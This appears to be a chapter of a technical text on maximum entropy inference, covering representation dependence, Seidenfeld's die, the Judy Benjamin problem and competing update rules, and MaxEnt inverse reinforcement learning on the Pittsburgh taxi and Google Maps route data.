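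Halpern and Koller conclude that a representation-independent procedure that ignores irrelevant information is essentially entailment. For constraints that state probabilities, the proof needs the full strength of robustness. They had made a stronger claim in 1995, which Manfred Jaeger showed was wrong. One exception is a procedure that is representation independent and goes beyond logic, though nobody would want to use it. If the only information is that some event has a probability of at least 1/4, the procedure concludes that the probability is at least 1/3, and otherwise it sticks to entailment.

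### Limiting the changes of description

One could argue that the answer should depend on the choice of language, because that choice expresses the modeller's assumptions about the world. Halpern and Koller have some sympathy with this view but describe a case where it seems wrong. Two agents have different sensors and therefore different vocabularies, but both can describe the distance to a tree, and neither has observed anything yet. If vocabulary alone determined their expectations, they would disagree about the distance, and each would change its mind if they swapped sensors.

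As a compromise, Halpern and Koller require the same answer only under changes of description that the modeller considers reasonable. The modeller might accept replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green", for example, but would reject replacing "red" with "sparrow". For each description, the modeller chooses a set of baseline distributions. Given some constraints, the procedure replaces each baseline with the closest distribution, in relative entropy, that satisfies them. Halpern and Koller proved that the answers stay the same under a given faithful translation exactly when the two sets of baselines correspond under it, meaning that they give matching events matching probabilities. Plain maximum entropy uses a single uniform baseline in every description, and a uniform distribution over six faces doesn't correspond to a uniform distribution over Seidenfeld's fourteen outcomes.

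A modeller who wants to keep independence by default can use every baseline in which, for example, an object's colour is independent of its species. The procedure then works under any faithful redescription of colours in terms of colours and of species in terms of species. However, without further constraints, it doesn't assign any particular probability to the object being colourful.

*Measure Selection* (Jaeger 1998) derives the right level of detail from the constraints. Jaeger's method merges all outcomes that the constraints do not distinguish, maximizes entropy over the merged outcomes, and leaves open how the probability divides within each. Suppose the probability of life on Mars is at most 90%. Ordinary maximum entropy gives 50% if "life" is a single property, and 75% if it means "plant life or animal life". Jaeger's method gives 50% in both cases but no separate figure for plants.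 Seidenfeld's constraint depends only on the number of spots, so Jaeger's method would merge the fourteen outcomes back into six faces.

Jaeger acknowledges that his method loses precision and that its results can jump abruptly. If the only constraint is that a die shows a six with probability at most 90%, the method assigns a probability of 50% to a six, because the constraint does not distinguish between the other five faces. A limit of 99.9% gives the same result. At 100% the constraint is empty, and the method produces no conclusion. Most people would still say one in six, because they know a die has six faces.

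### Symmetry and missing knowledge

Jaynes responded to such problems by looking for symmetries. In 1973 he applied this approach to Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer may be 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on how one picks the chord. Jaynes argued that because the problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, the answer must not change when the circle is moved or scaled. He concluded that only 1/2 meets this condition, though not everyone has accepted his solution.

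Symmetry is a good guide to choosing the die's outcomes. Rotating a cube can bring any face to the top, so before anyone reports an average there is no reason to treat the faces differently. When a 3 is split into three outcomes, no rotation swaps just one of them with the single outcome for a 1. Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, concludes that six outcomes are the natural choice even if the die may be loaded, and that representation dependence is a problem only where no natural choice exists. There is usually no natural choice for a driver's possible routes, because nothing like a rotation turns one route into another.

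The mathematicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská defended maximum entropy differently. They had proved in 1990 that it is the only inference process that obeys certain common-sense principles, and Paris argued in *Common sense and maximum entropy* (1998) that a single principle is enough. Independence of representation cannot be among the principles, because Paris had shown in 1994 that no process that always selects one distribution can keep its answers when a formula such as "plant life or animal life" replaces a simple property. In *In defense of the maximum entropy inference process* (1997), Paris and Vencovská rejected independence of representation as a requirement. According to Jaeger, they argued that whether someone uses one property or two is itself relevant information and may legitimately affect the conclusion.

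Paris (2014) restated the defence in *What You See Is What You Get*, published in *Entropy*. He considers Seidenfeld's fourteen outcomes without the average, where maximum entropy assigns a probability of 1/14 to a 1 on top. The method's only input is a list of fourteen alternatives, exactly one of which is true. The same list could describe a solid with fourteen faces, and then 1/14 would be the sensible answer. If someone sorted those fourteen faces into six groups and mentioned only the groups, the method would wrongly give each group 1/6. In Paris's view, critics withhold what they know about the die and then use that knowledge to ridicule the answer.

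On this account, a modeller who uses maximum entropy must include everything relevant. Paris admits that this is a serious obstacle in practice, and that he can't say precisely why facts about his dog are irrelevant to a throw. Anyone who thinks the fourteen outcomes express all the relevant knowledge should accept 1/14 and not blame the method, because "you were the one who decided what the relevant knowledge was".

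Maximum entropy does not contradict itself here, because the two lists contain different information. This explanation is less helpful to someone who has to write the list. Once the die averages 55/14, the missing knowledge cannot be added as another constraint, because requiring each face to have a probability of 1/6 would contradict the average. The modeller knows that the faces were equally likely before the average was imposed, and has to express this through the outcome space or the baseline. Paris's remedy changes the outcome space so that the outcomes record how the side faces compare with the top under every possible renumbering of the die, not just the usual one. Each face then gets an equal share again.

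### The safest bet

Grünwald interprets the maximum-entropy distribution as a betting strategy. A lottery has one ticket for each outcome, and all tickets have the same price and the same payout if they win. A gambler divides her capital among the tickets, collects the winnings, and bets everything again in the next round. Over many rounds, her capital grows fastest if she maximizes the expected logarithm of the share she puts on the winning outcome. If she knew the true probabilities, she would match her shares to them. If she knows only some averages, the maximum-entropy probabilities are the shares that give her the highest guaranteed growth rate across all distributions with those averages.

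*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a short proof. Let the gambler's loss be minus the logarithm of the share she bet on the outcome that occurs, and let $p$ be the maximum-entropy distribution. As in the proof that the exponential form maximizes entropy, the average of $\log p(x)$ is the same under every distribution with the required averages, so the expected loss from betting $p$ is $H(p)$ whichever of these distributions is the true one. Any other strategy has an expected loss greater than $H(p)$ if the true distribution is $p$, so its worst case is worse.

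Suppose each of six tickets costs one unit and pays six. For Jaynes's average of 4.5, the guaranteed growth rate is ln 6 minus the entropy of 1.614, or 0.178, so the gambler's capital grows by about 19.5% a round in the long run. An average of 55/14 guarantees only about 3.2% a round. If the lottery instead has a ticket for each of Seidenfeld's fourteen outcomes, and each pays fourteen, knowing that average guarantees no growth, because the odds already imply it.

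The six-outcome and fourteen-outcome answers are thus the safest bets against different odds. In the fourteen-outcome lottery, covering a 3 takes three tickets, so a 3 pays less than five units per unit staked, while a 1 pays fourteen. A gambler who divided her stake by the fourteen-outcome shares when all six faces paid the same odds could lose heavily. If the die showed only 1s and 6s, in proportions that averaged 55/14, her capital would shrink by about 18% a round.

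Grünwald argues that because the maximum-entropy answer is a bet, nobody should use it as an estimate of the true distribution for every purpose. It is safe for calculating the average of any quantity that is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, since that average is the same for every distribution that meets the constraints. The gambler's expected growth rate is one such average, so she knows what growth to expect even if her probabilities are wrong. The constraints don't fix the probability of a six, however, which could be anything from 0 to 70% if the average roll is 4.5. Grünwald regards the maximum-entropy answer to questions like this as arbitrary when no baseline is available.

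He also suggests a partial repair, treating the possible values of the features, instead of the outcomes, as equally probable at the outset. The number of spots has six values however finely someone sorts the throws, so the sorting no longer affects the probability of a six. Similarly, splitting the driver's inland road into two variants would leave the river weight at 1.386. The repair works only for questions that the feature values can answer. For example, the number on top doesn't determine whether the visible side faces add up to less than that number. For such questions, Grünwald recommends not using maximum entropy at all.

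The game interpretation has limits. Grünwald and Dawid say they neither advocate nor criticize maximum entropy. Preparing for the worst case can be too cautious, and the conflict with Bayesian updating remains. The result also depends on the logarithmic loss, and a different loss function leads to a different kind of entropy. Even with this loss, the highest-entropy distribution may not be the safest forecast if the constraints leave a gap between the allowed distributions. In one of Grünwald's examples, the probability of an event is known to be either 0.1 or 0.95. Entropy is higher at 0.1, but that would be a very bad forecast if the truth were 0.95. The safest forecast is 0.5.

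For reward learning, the game justifies interpreting a weight only as a tool for prediction, and only when the prediction will be scored logarithmically.

### Once the baseline is fixed

Minimizing relative entropy gives the same answer at every level of detail, provided that the baseline gives each event the same probability in every description. With a baseline $q$, an outcome $x$ with $n$ spots on top has probability $q(x)e^{wn}/Z(w)$. Adding up all the outcomes with face $n$ on top gives

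$$p_n = \frac{q_n\,e^{wn}}{Z(w)},$$

where $q_n$ is the baseline probability of the face. How the baseline divides $q_n$ among finer outcomes makes no difference.

The modeller can get the six-outcome answer from Seidenfeld's list by splitting a baseline probability of 1/6 for each face equally among that face's outcomes, so the single outcome for a 1 gets 1/6, each of the two for a 2 gets 1/12, and each of the three for a 3 gets 1/18. Baseline probabilities of 1/14, 2/14, 3/14, 2/14, 3/14 and 3/14 for the six faces give the fourteen-outcome answer. Grünwald proves the general result and explains it through the lottery, where the tickets change but their prices change with them, so the gambler faces essentially the same game. The new description must still be able to express the constraint. Merging 5 and 6 into "high" would fail because the modeller could no longer calculate the average number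 of spots.

The baseline still needs to be justified. For a die, the cube's symmetry justifies it, and in work on language models the baseline is usually an earlier version of the model. In reward learning, the baseline is what the model predicts when every weight is zero, so it is how the learner expects a demonstrator with no preferences about the listed features to behave. If someone's throws average 55/14, the learner infers a weight of 0.149 per spot if indifference means choosing all six faces equally often, and a weight of zero if it means choosing all fourteen outcomes equally often. The learner cannot tell from the throws alone which meaning of indifference is right.

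## The Judy Benjamin problem

In the Judy Benjamin problem, most people accept the baseline and still reject the maximum-entropy answer, whereas agreeing on a baseline settled the die problem at every level of detail. The new information is a conditional probability, which concerns only what happens if some condition holds. A reward learner gets this kind of information whenever its demonstrations come from only part of the situation it has to model.

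### A message by radio

Van Fraassen (1981) posed the problem in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, using the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin and her Blue Army patrol get lost during war games. The terrain has a Blue region and a Red region, each divided into a headquarters area and a second company area, and Judy considers all four areas equally likely. She radios a duty officer, who doesn't know whether the patrol has strayed into Red territory but tells her that if it has, the probability is 3/4 that it is in the Red headquarters area. Then the radio fails. The problem is to determine what probability Judy should now assign to being in Blue territory.

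Most people say the probability that the patrol is in Red is still one half. Van Fraassen informally surveyed seminar and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly gave this answer, according to *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013), which dates from 1997. The officer seems to have said nothing about which region the patrol is in, so only the split within Red should change, to 3/8 for the headquarters area and 1/8 for the second company area.

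Minimizing relative entropy gives a different answer. Let $b$ be the new probability of Blue and $q$ the probability that the officer announced. Judy has no news that distinguishes the two Blue areas, so each gets $b/2$, while the Red areas get $(1-b)q$ and $(1-b)(1-q)$. Because the baseline is uniform, the task is to maximize the entropy over the four areas, which is

$$H_4 = -b\log b-(1-b)\log(1-b)+b\log 2+(1-b)H,$$

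where $H=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$ is the entropy of the split within Red. The first two terms measure the uncertainty about the region, and the last two measure the uncertainty about the area once the region is known. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{1-b}{b}+\log 2-H=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{Blue})=\frac{2}{2+e^{H}}.$$

Before the message, $H$ is ln 2 and the formula gives Blue a probability of one half. With $q=3/4$, $H$ falls to 0.5623 and Blue rises to 0.533. Van Fraassen, who rounded slightly differently, gave 0.117 for the Red second company area, 0.351 for the Red headquarters area and 0.532 for Blue. If the officer had announced 7/8, Blue would have risen to 0.578, and it approaches 2/3 as $q$ approaches 1. Van Fraassen joked that Judy seems to be indulging in wishful thinking, because she feels safer the more likely it is that, if she is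 in Red, she is next to the enemy's headquarters.

### Why Blue gains

The quantity $e^H$ is the number of equally likely areas that would be as uncertain as the actual split within Red. It was 2 before the message and is 1.755 afterwards, while Blue still has two equally likely areas, so the new odds of Blue to Red are 2 to 1.755. Similarly, with Seidenfeld's die, a face with three outcomes got more probability than a face with one. Here Red loses probability because it has become more predictable. An announcement of 1/4 would have made Red equally predictable and raised Blue by the same amount, and only an announcement of 1/2 would have left Blue unchanged.

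Blue's probability still rises under a different outcome space, but the size of the increase can change. If Judy treats Blue as a single area and gives each of the three areas a baseline probability of one third, Blue rises from 0.333 to 0.363. If she instead keeps Blue's baseline at one half, she gets 0.533 again.

In one situation 0.533 would be the right answer. Suppose the army drops a thousand patrols, each into one of the four areas by a fair and independent draw, and Judy's is one of them. The officer reports that three quarters of the patrols in Red are in the headquarters area. A fair draw is more likely to produce such a lopsided split among few patrols than among many, so the report is evidence that fewer patrols landed in Red than in Blue. Counting arrangements as Skyrms did for throws of a die shows that nearly all those that fit the report have about 53.3% of the patrols in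 Blue.

However, this reasoning requires Judy to keep believing that the draw was fair after hearing of a result that a fair draw would almost never produce. Most people in her position would instead conclude that something had steered patrols in Red towards the headquarters area, and they would learn nothing from this about how many patrols were in Red.

### Conditional and joint statistics

A constraint on a conditional probability can be rewritten as a constraint on an average over all four areas. Van Fraassen defined a quantity that equals 1 in the Red headquarters area, 0 in the Red second company area and $q$ in Blue, and required its average to be $q$. Because the quantity equals $q$ throughout Blue, the constraint holds whenever the probability of the headquarters area given Red is $q$, whatever the probability of Blue.

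Subtracting $q$ from every feature value gives an equivalent feature with values $1-q$, $-q$ and 0, whose average must be zero. Its weight is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 1.099 when $q$ is the officer's 3/4. Multiplying the feature by this weight gives a reward of 0.275 for the Red headquarters area, −0.824 for the Red second company area, and zero for each Blue area.

This feature is strange because the data determine the feature itself, while the required average is always zero. If the officer had said 7/8, the feature's values in both Red areas would have been different. In the die and road examples, the modeller fixed the features and the data supplied the averages. The number of spots on a die's face doesn't depend on how the throws turn out, and a road is riverside or not before anyone drives on it.

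Suppose the officer had instead announced probabilities of 3/8 for being in the Red headquarters area and 1/8 for being in the Red second company area. Each is a joint probability of being in Red and in that particular area. The odds within Red are still three to one, but the probabilities add up to one half, so the probability of being in Blue must also be one half.

| Constraint | Red headquarters | Red second company | Blue | Rewards of the two Red areas, relative to one Blue area |
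|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional: 3/4 within Red | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.533 | 0.275 and −0.824 |
| Joint: 3/8 and 1/8 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.405 and −0.693 |

In both rows, the Red headquarters area has 1.099 more reward than the Red second company area. The rows differ only in how Red compares with Blue, and in the conditional case no observation supports that comparison. Anyone who prefers a probability of 1/2 for Blue can add it as a constraint when maximizing entropy. The dispute is about whether the officer's silence on the region justifies that constraint.

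### The argument from continuity

Van Fraassen had sympathized with minimizing relative entropy because it extends two accepted rules, conditioning and Jeffrey's rule. Jeffrey's rule applies when someone learns new probabilities for a complete list of exclusive alternatives. The learner adopts those probabilities and leaves the proportions within each alternative unchanged. Judy's message fits neither rule because it gives no probability for Blue.

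As his note went to press, van Fraassen added a footnote with the philosopher Peter Williams's reply to the complaint about wishful thinking. If the officer announces a probability of 1, Judy learns that she isn't in the Red second company area. This rules out one of four equally likely areas, and two of the remaining three are Blue, so her probability for Blue becomes 2/3. A rule that keeps Blue at 1/2 for every smaller value of $q$ would have to jump to 2/3 at $q = 1$. If the answer should change smoothly with $q$, announcements close to 1 must raise the probability of Blue above 1/2.

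Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986), in *A problem for relative information minimizers, continued*, took up the search for a suitable rule. Their first principle, which van Fraassen's later work also laid down, is that a rule must agree with conditioning when $q$ is 0 or 1. Minimizing relative entropy satisfies this principle, but so do other rules. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, complain that these rivals each give Red a different probability and that nobody has a principled reason for choosing among them.

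Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, derived a general formula that shows how much the choice matters. It covers four measures of the distance between the old and new probabilities, all of which agree with Jeffrey's rule where that rule applies. For Judy's four areas, the formula gives these probabilities for Blue:

| Distance minimized | $q=3/4$ | $q=7/8$ | $q$ approaching 1 |
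|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.533 | 0.578 | 0.667 |
| Hellinger distance (squared differences between square roots of probabilities) | 0.517 | 0.546 | 0.667 |
| Chi-squared (squared differences divided by the baseline) | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.667 |
| Inverse relative entropy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Continuity therefore rules out only the last of the four rows. It supports a rise in the probability of Blue for announcements near certainty, but barely constrains the size of the rise at 3/4.

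### The case for one half

Douven and Romeijn defend the popular answer. They give an example in which learning "if A, then B" seems to amount to more than ruling out A without B. Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel. Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area if it rains, so she tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have drinks there. Merely ruling out "rain and drinks" would make rain less probable, but Sarah has no reason to think rain is less likely than before.

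Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah also learns that something will prevent them from going indoors. If she conditions on this too, and considers it independent of the weather, her probability of rain stays the same. Their reply rescues conditioning but also weakens the argument from continuity. If the officer's announcement gives further information about how he arrived at it, two thirds need not be the right answer even when he announces a probability of 1.

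For cases like Judy's, Douven and Romeijn recommend Adams conditioning, a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley, which changes the probabilities within Red and holds Red's total fixed. They point out that this is Jeffrey's rule with the total of one half included as part of the input. It also minimizes the inverse relative entropy, in which the baseline $p$ and the new distribution $p'$ swap places:

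$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}.$$

Only the terms $-\tfrac12\log b-\tfrac12\log(1-b)$ depend on the new probability $b$ of Blue, and their sum is smallest at $b=1/2$. The split within Red adds the same amount for every $b$, so it doesn't affect the choice of $b$. In ordinary relative entropy, the new probabilities multiply the logarithms, so an uneven split within Red adds less when Red is less probable. Judy can therefore reduce the relative entropy by moving probability to Blue.

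Eva and colleagues also favour the inverse distance, arguing that it suits someone who wants their beliefs to be as accurate as possible. But they endorse ordinary conditioning when $q$ is exactly 1, where the inverse distance is infinite for every permitted distribution. Their answer therefore stays at one half as $q$ approaches 1, then jumps to two thirds at $q = 1$.

Douven and Romeijn accept that learning a conditional can change the probability of its "if" part. In another of their examples, Kate thinks that Henry may have robbed a jeweller but doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, and Kate becomes more confident that Henry isn't the robber. To cover such cases, they give each alternative in the Hellinger distance a weight that measures how strongly its probability resists change. In one calculation, Red starts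 at 0.80 and a message sets the odds within it at three to one. Red ends at 0.71 with equal weights, and at 0.13 if one area in each region has a hundred times the weight of the others. Douven and Romeijn suggest that choosing the weights may be a matter of skill, with no further rule to settle it.

The mathematician Randall McCutcheon offers a sharper objection to the answer of 1/2 in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*. He considers an officer who has ruled out the Red second company area but not the Red headquarters area or Blue. The officer could say that if Judy is in Red, she is certainly not in the second company area. He could also say that if she is not in the Red headquarters area, she is certainly not in the Red second company area. Holding the probability of the "if" part fixed gives 1/2 for Blue after the first sentence and 3/4 after the second. Yet an officer who always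 used one form would speak in exactly the same circumstances as an officer who always used the other, so Judy would learn the same thing from either.

### What the officer could have said

Minimizing relative entropy also conflicts with conditioning. Friedman and Shimony's argument about the die applies to Judy too. Minimizing relative entropy raises the probability of Blue for every announcement except 1/2, which leaves it unchanged. So if she knew a message of this form was coming, she would have to be practically certain that the officer would announce 1/2. Seidenfeld proved in 1986, under weak conditions, that conditioning in a larger space cannot reproduce the relative-entropy answers to messages of this kind.

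Grove and Halpern nevertheless think that Judy should condition in a larger space. Van Fraassen treats the message as a constraint on Judy's beliefs, while they treat it as a true report of the officer's beliefs. They assume that the officer has a probability for each of the four areas, and that Judy initially considers every combination of these probabilities equally likely. They also assume that he always announces his value of $q$ and nothing else, and that Judy trusts him, so her probabilities are the averages of those he might have. Under these assumptions, the officer's probability for Blue is independent of his $q$, so Judy's probability for Blue stays at one half whatever he announces.

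This also answers Williams. Grove and Halpern allow for rounding, so an announcement of 1 means that the second company area has at most a tiny share $\epsilon$ of Red's probability. If Judy learned instead that the area's unconditional probability was at most $\epsilon$, her probability for Blue would be close to 2/3, because that condition is easier to meet when Red is improbable. The two reports sound almost identical, but they correspond to different events in the larger space.

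The starting beliefs in this solution depend on how the modeller describes the officer's probabilities, much as Jaynes's answers for continuous quantities do. Grove and Halpern mention that Judy could spread her beliefs evenly over the squares of three of the probabilities, or over the probability of Red and the splits within the two regions. In both cases the announcement would leave her probability for each region unchanged, though with squares her probability for Blue would be 3/7.

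Other starting beliefs make the announcement informative. McCutcheon objects that Grove and Halpern's assumption makes the officer's probability for Blue over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as below 0.001, even though good evidence that the patrol was in Red would put it below 0.001. The assumption also has no parameter for how much evidence the officer has.

McCutcheon models that evidence with a simulated poker game. Four players, one for each area, start with $250 each and play fair hands for stakes of about 20 cents. A player's share of the money represents the officer's probability for that area. When the two Red players' money is in the ratio three to one and Blue is still in the game, the Blue players hold on average 52.7% of the money in simulations of up to 75,000 hands, and 49.2% in simulations of up to 250,000. Whether Blue's probability rises or falls from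 its initial 50% therefore depends on how much evidence Judy expects the officer to have, and McCutcheon concludes that the problem has no canonical answer.

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, ask when someone can safely ignore the larger space. They use the puzzle of three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names *b*. Simply ruling out that *b* survives raises *a*'s chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2. But the jailer had to name *b* if *c* survives, whereas he could have named either *b* or *c* if *a* survives. If he would have chosen between them at random, *a*'s chance remains 1/3. Ignoring the larger space is safe only if the message was equally likely under every possibility it leaves open.

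Minimizing relative entropy does worse. Grünwald and Halpern consider messages simpler than Judy's, each announcing the probabilities of two overlapping events. If there are two possible messages, minimizing relative entropy can agree with conditioning in the larger space for both only if the update for each message reduces to Jeffrey's rule. That happens when adjusting the probability of one event already gives the other its announced value, which is true for almost no pair of announced probabilities. The exception they make is for averages over many observations, where minimizing relative entropy and conditioning nearly agree.

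A larger space alone doesn't determine an answer. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) proves that almost any response to such information follows from Bayes' rule for some choice of possible messages and of the circumstances in which each is sent. Conditioning can even give Blue a probability of 0.533 if Judy could also have received messages that would have lowered it, such as a plain statement that she was in Red.

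One defence of maximum entropy does not use the officer's probabilities. It divides the map into many small squares and counts every set that contains three times as many squares from the Red headquarters area as from the Red second company area. In nearly all of these sets, about 55% of the squares are Blue. This share is close to the relative-entropy answer and approaches the same limit of 2/3. But if all sets were equally likely beforehand, Judy would have expected almost equal numbers of squares from the two Red areas. The count therefore relies on the same near-certainty about the message as the story of the thousand patrols.

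Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, interprets the relative-entropy answer as a form of charity towards the officer, in which Judy assumes that his report omits nothing relevant. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, responds with an example that supports the inverse distance and proposes a different account of the assumptions behind the relative-entropy answer. Both justify a number by adding assumptions about the source of the message. Huisman (2014), in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences*, does not choose a number and holds that the rational response is generally a family of probability distributions. This seems the most defensible position if Judy knows nothing about how the officer chose his words, although it gives her little help in deciding where to go.

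### Demonstrations from one region

A record of behaviour can have the same gap as the officer's message. Suppose a driver has two northern routes and two southern routes to work, and the only traffic camera is in the north. It shows the driver taking the river road, one of the northern routes, on 75% of northern trips, but we don't know how often the driver goes south.

If the modeller treats the 75% as a conditional constraint and uses a uniform baseline over the four routes, maximum entropy assigns 53.3% of trips to the south. Interpreted as a reward, this means the driver slightly prefers the southern pair of routes to the northern pair, but the camera recorded no such preference. The counting argument would support the forecast if the driver chose routes uniformly at random and the 75% arose by chance, but a modeller who infers a reward assumes that the 75% reflects what the driver wants.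 The forecast is even harder to justify if chance decides which half of the city the driver must cross.

Treating the recorded trips as all of the driver's trips is a worse mistake. It sets the required share of southern trips to zero, so a learner that allows some slack will infer a strong dislike of the south only because the city put its camera in the north.

A second source of data can supply the share of trips that go north. If a fuel log shows that this share is half, the modeller can use joint frequencies of 3/8 and 1/8 for the northern routes and 1/2 for the south. Without such a source, the modeller can fit only the choice between the two northern routes. The data then support a reward difference of ln 3, or 1.099, between the river road and the other northern road, but do not determine how either compares with the south.

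If the modeller attributes that difference to a "riverside" feature, the weight of 1.099 applies throughout the city, including the south. The predicted share of southern trips is then one half if one southern road is riverside, one third if neither is, and three fifths if both are. These predictions assume that the driver values rivers equally in both halves of the city, which footage from the north cannot test.

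Even the 75% is reliable only if the camera was equally likely to record every northern trip, a condition that corresponds to Grünwald and Halpern's condition on the jailer. If the camera records every trip on the river road but only one in three on the other road, the river road will make up 75% of the recorded northern trips for a driver who uses both roads equally often.

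## Taxi routes and gambles

A driver usually chooses a route through a series of turns, and the result of an action may depend on chance. The modeller must therefore decide whether to spread probability over whole routes or over single turns, and whether the entropy should include random events or only the demonstrator's choices. Either decision can change the inferred weight on a feature from zero to a value that implies a clear preference.

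### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues tested MaxEnt IRL on GPS records of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, which covered more than 100,000 miles of driving over twelve weeks. They knew of no IRL study with more data. They matched the GPS positions to a road map, divided the record into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the remaining trips and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

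The map had over 300,000 road segments, which served as the states, and 900,000 transitions between them. Twenty-two features described each route by its miles on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with each number of lanes, and by how often it went straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. Each trip had a known destination, and all drivers and destinations shared one set of weights. The model included only a fixed set of reasonably good routes, to save time and limit loops. The fitting algorithm also had much the same effect as a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

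The features did not include the time of day or the weather, and none distinguished a particular road from others of its type. If drivers avoided one steep street in winter, the learner could only lower the weights that the street shared with similar roads across the city. Ziebart and colleagues suggested adding such features in future work.

They compared MaxEnt IRL with three other methods. The simplest predicts the fastest route, using travel times based on each road's speed. Maximum margin planning, a method from 2006, looks for weights under which the demonstrated route has a higher reward than all others by a clear margin, and predicts a best route without giving probabilities. The third method applies the Boltzmann model to each turn, so a turn's probability is proportional to the exponential of the reward of the best route that follows it. It can predict either its most probable route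 or the route with the highest reward under its weights.

| Method | Average overlap with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% overlap | Average log-probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Turn-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Turn-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
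| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL scored best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Its overlap score, however, was only about one percentage point higher than the turn-based model's.

Adding features helped more. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues added information about the driver's situation to the model. According to their later review, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, this information covered time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. The average overlap rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of trips had at least 90% overlap. In the same comparison, the fastest-route method scored 72.5% and 44.0% on these measures, so the test trips were about as hard to predict as before.

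### Whole routes or single turns

Suppose three equally good routes lead from home to work. One has its own first turn, while the other two share a first turn and separate at a later junction. The turn-based model gives each first turn a probability of one half, then splits the shared turn's half equally between its two routes, so the three routes get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. MaxEnt IRL gives each route 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues used a layout like this to explain why they spread probability over whole routes.

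Both predictions maximize an entropy. At each junction taken by itself, an even split has the highest entropy. But if $s$ is the share of trips that take the shared turn, the entropy over the three routes is

$$-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)+s\log 2.$$

Only trips that take the shared turn reach the second junction, and the last term is the uncertainty that this junction adds. The term moves the maximum from $s=1/2$ to $s=2/3$, and the entropy rises from 1.040 to 1.099. Blue gained probability in the Judy Benjamin problem for the same reason, since it had more uncertainty left inside it than Red.

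The two models therefore disagree about how an indifferent driver behaves. Let the only feature be "separate", which is 1 for the route with its own road and 0 for the others. A driver who splits trips 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 matches the turn-based model exactly, and the weight is zero. MaxEnt IRL has to satisfy $e^w/(e^w+2)=1/2$, so it infers a weight of ln 2 for the separate route. A driver who takes each route a third of the time produces the reverse disagreement:

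| Driver's split (separate route first) | Weight in the turn-based model | Weight in MaxEnt IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.693 | 0 |

A modeller could also get the turn-based weights in this example from MaxEnt IRL by using 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 as the baseline distribution.

Ziebart and colleagues objected that the turn-based model can give different probabilities to equally good routes, and that the best route may not be the most probable. If both routes behind the shared turn have a reward of 0.3 and the separate route has a reward of zero, the model gives the separate route 42.6% and each of the better routes 28.7%. This tendency to favour routes with few junctions is called label bias. It can also make predictions depend on the direction of travel. If the three routes are equally good and leave work by different roads, the model predicts 1/2, 1/4 and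 1/4 for the drive to work but 1/3 each for the drive home.

These are good objections if drivers compare whole routes before setting off. But a driver who follows road signs and decides at each junction might behave as the turn-based model predicts. The Boltzmann model can't be used to decide between these cases, because it specifies only that better options are more probable, not whether an option is a turn or a route.

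Much larger data sets don't clearly favour either model. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road network with 200 million states and 110 million training trips by people using the app's navigation. The features include predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. The researchers compared methods in nine metropolitan areas and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route. For driving, the results were:

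| Reward function | Maximum margin | Turn-based | MaxEnt IRL | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network plus a parameter for each road | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

Changing from turns to routes made almost no difference to these scores, while the more flexible reward added about five percentage points. The scores test only the route with the highest reward, so they are a poor measure of how well each model spreads its probabilities. The evidence on that was mixed. The turn-based model gave the actual driving routes a higher average log-probability than MaxEnt IRL when the reward was a weighted sum of features (−3.93 against −4.44), but MaxEnt IRL was slightly ahead with the more flexible reward (−2.89 against −2.97).

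The mixed method considers all routes for a set number of steps and assumes the best route after that. With one step it is the turn-based model, and with no limit it is MaxEnt IRL. Using ten steps gave the best accuracy, and training was 70% faster than with MaxEnt IRL. The researchers suggest that people may do something similar, weighing many possibilities nearby and relying on approximations further ahead. Worldwide, the final model exactly predicted 15.9% more driving routes than a baseline of travel times with hand-tuned penalties.

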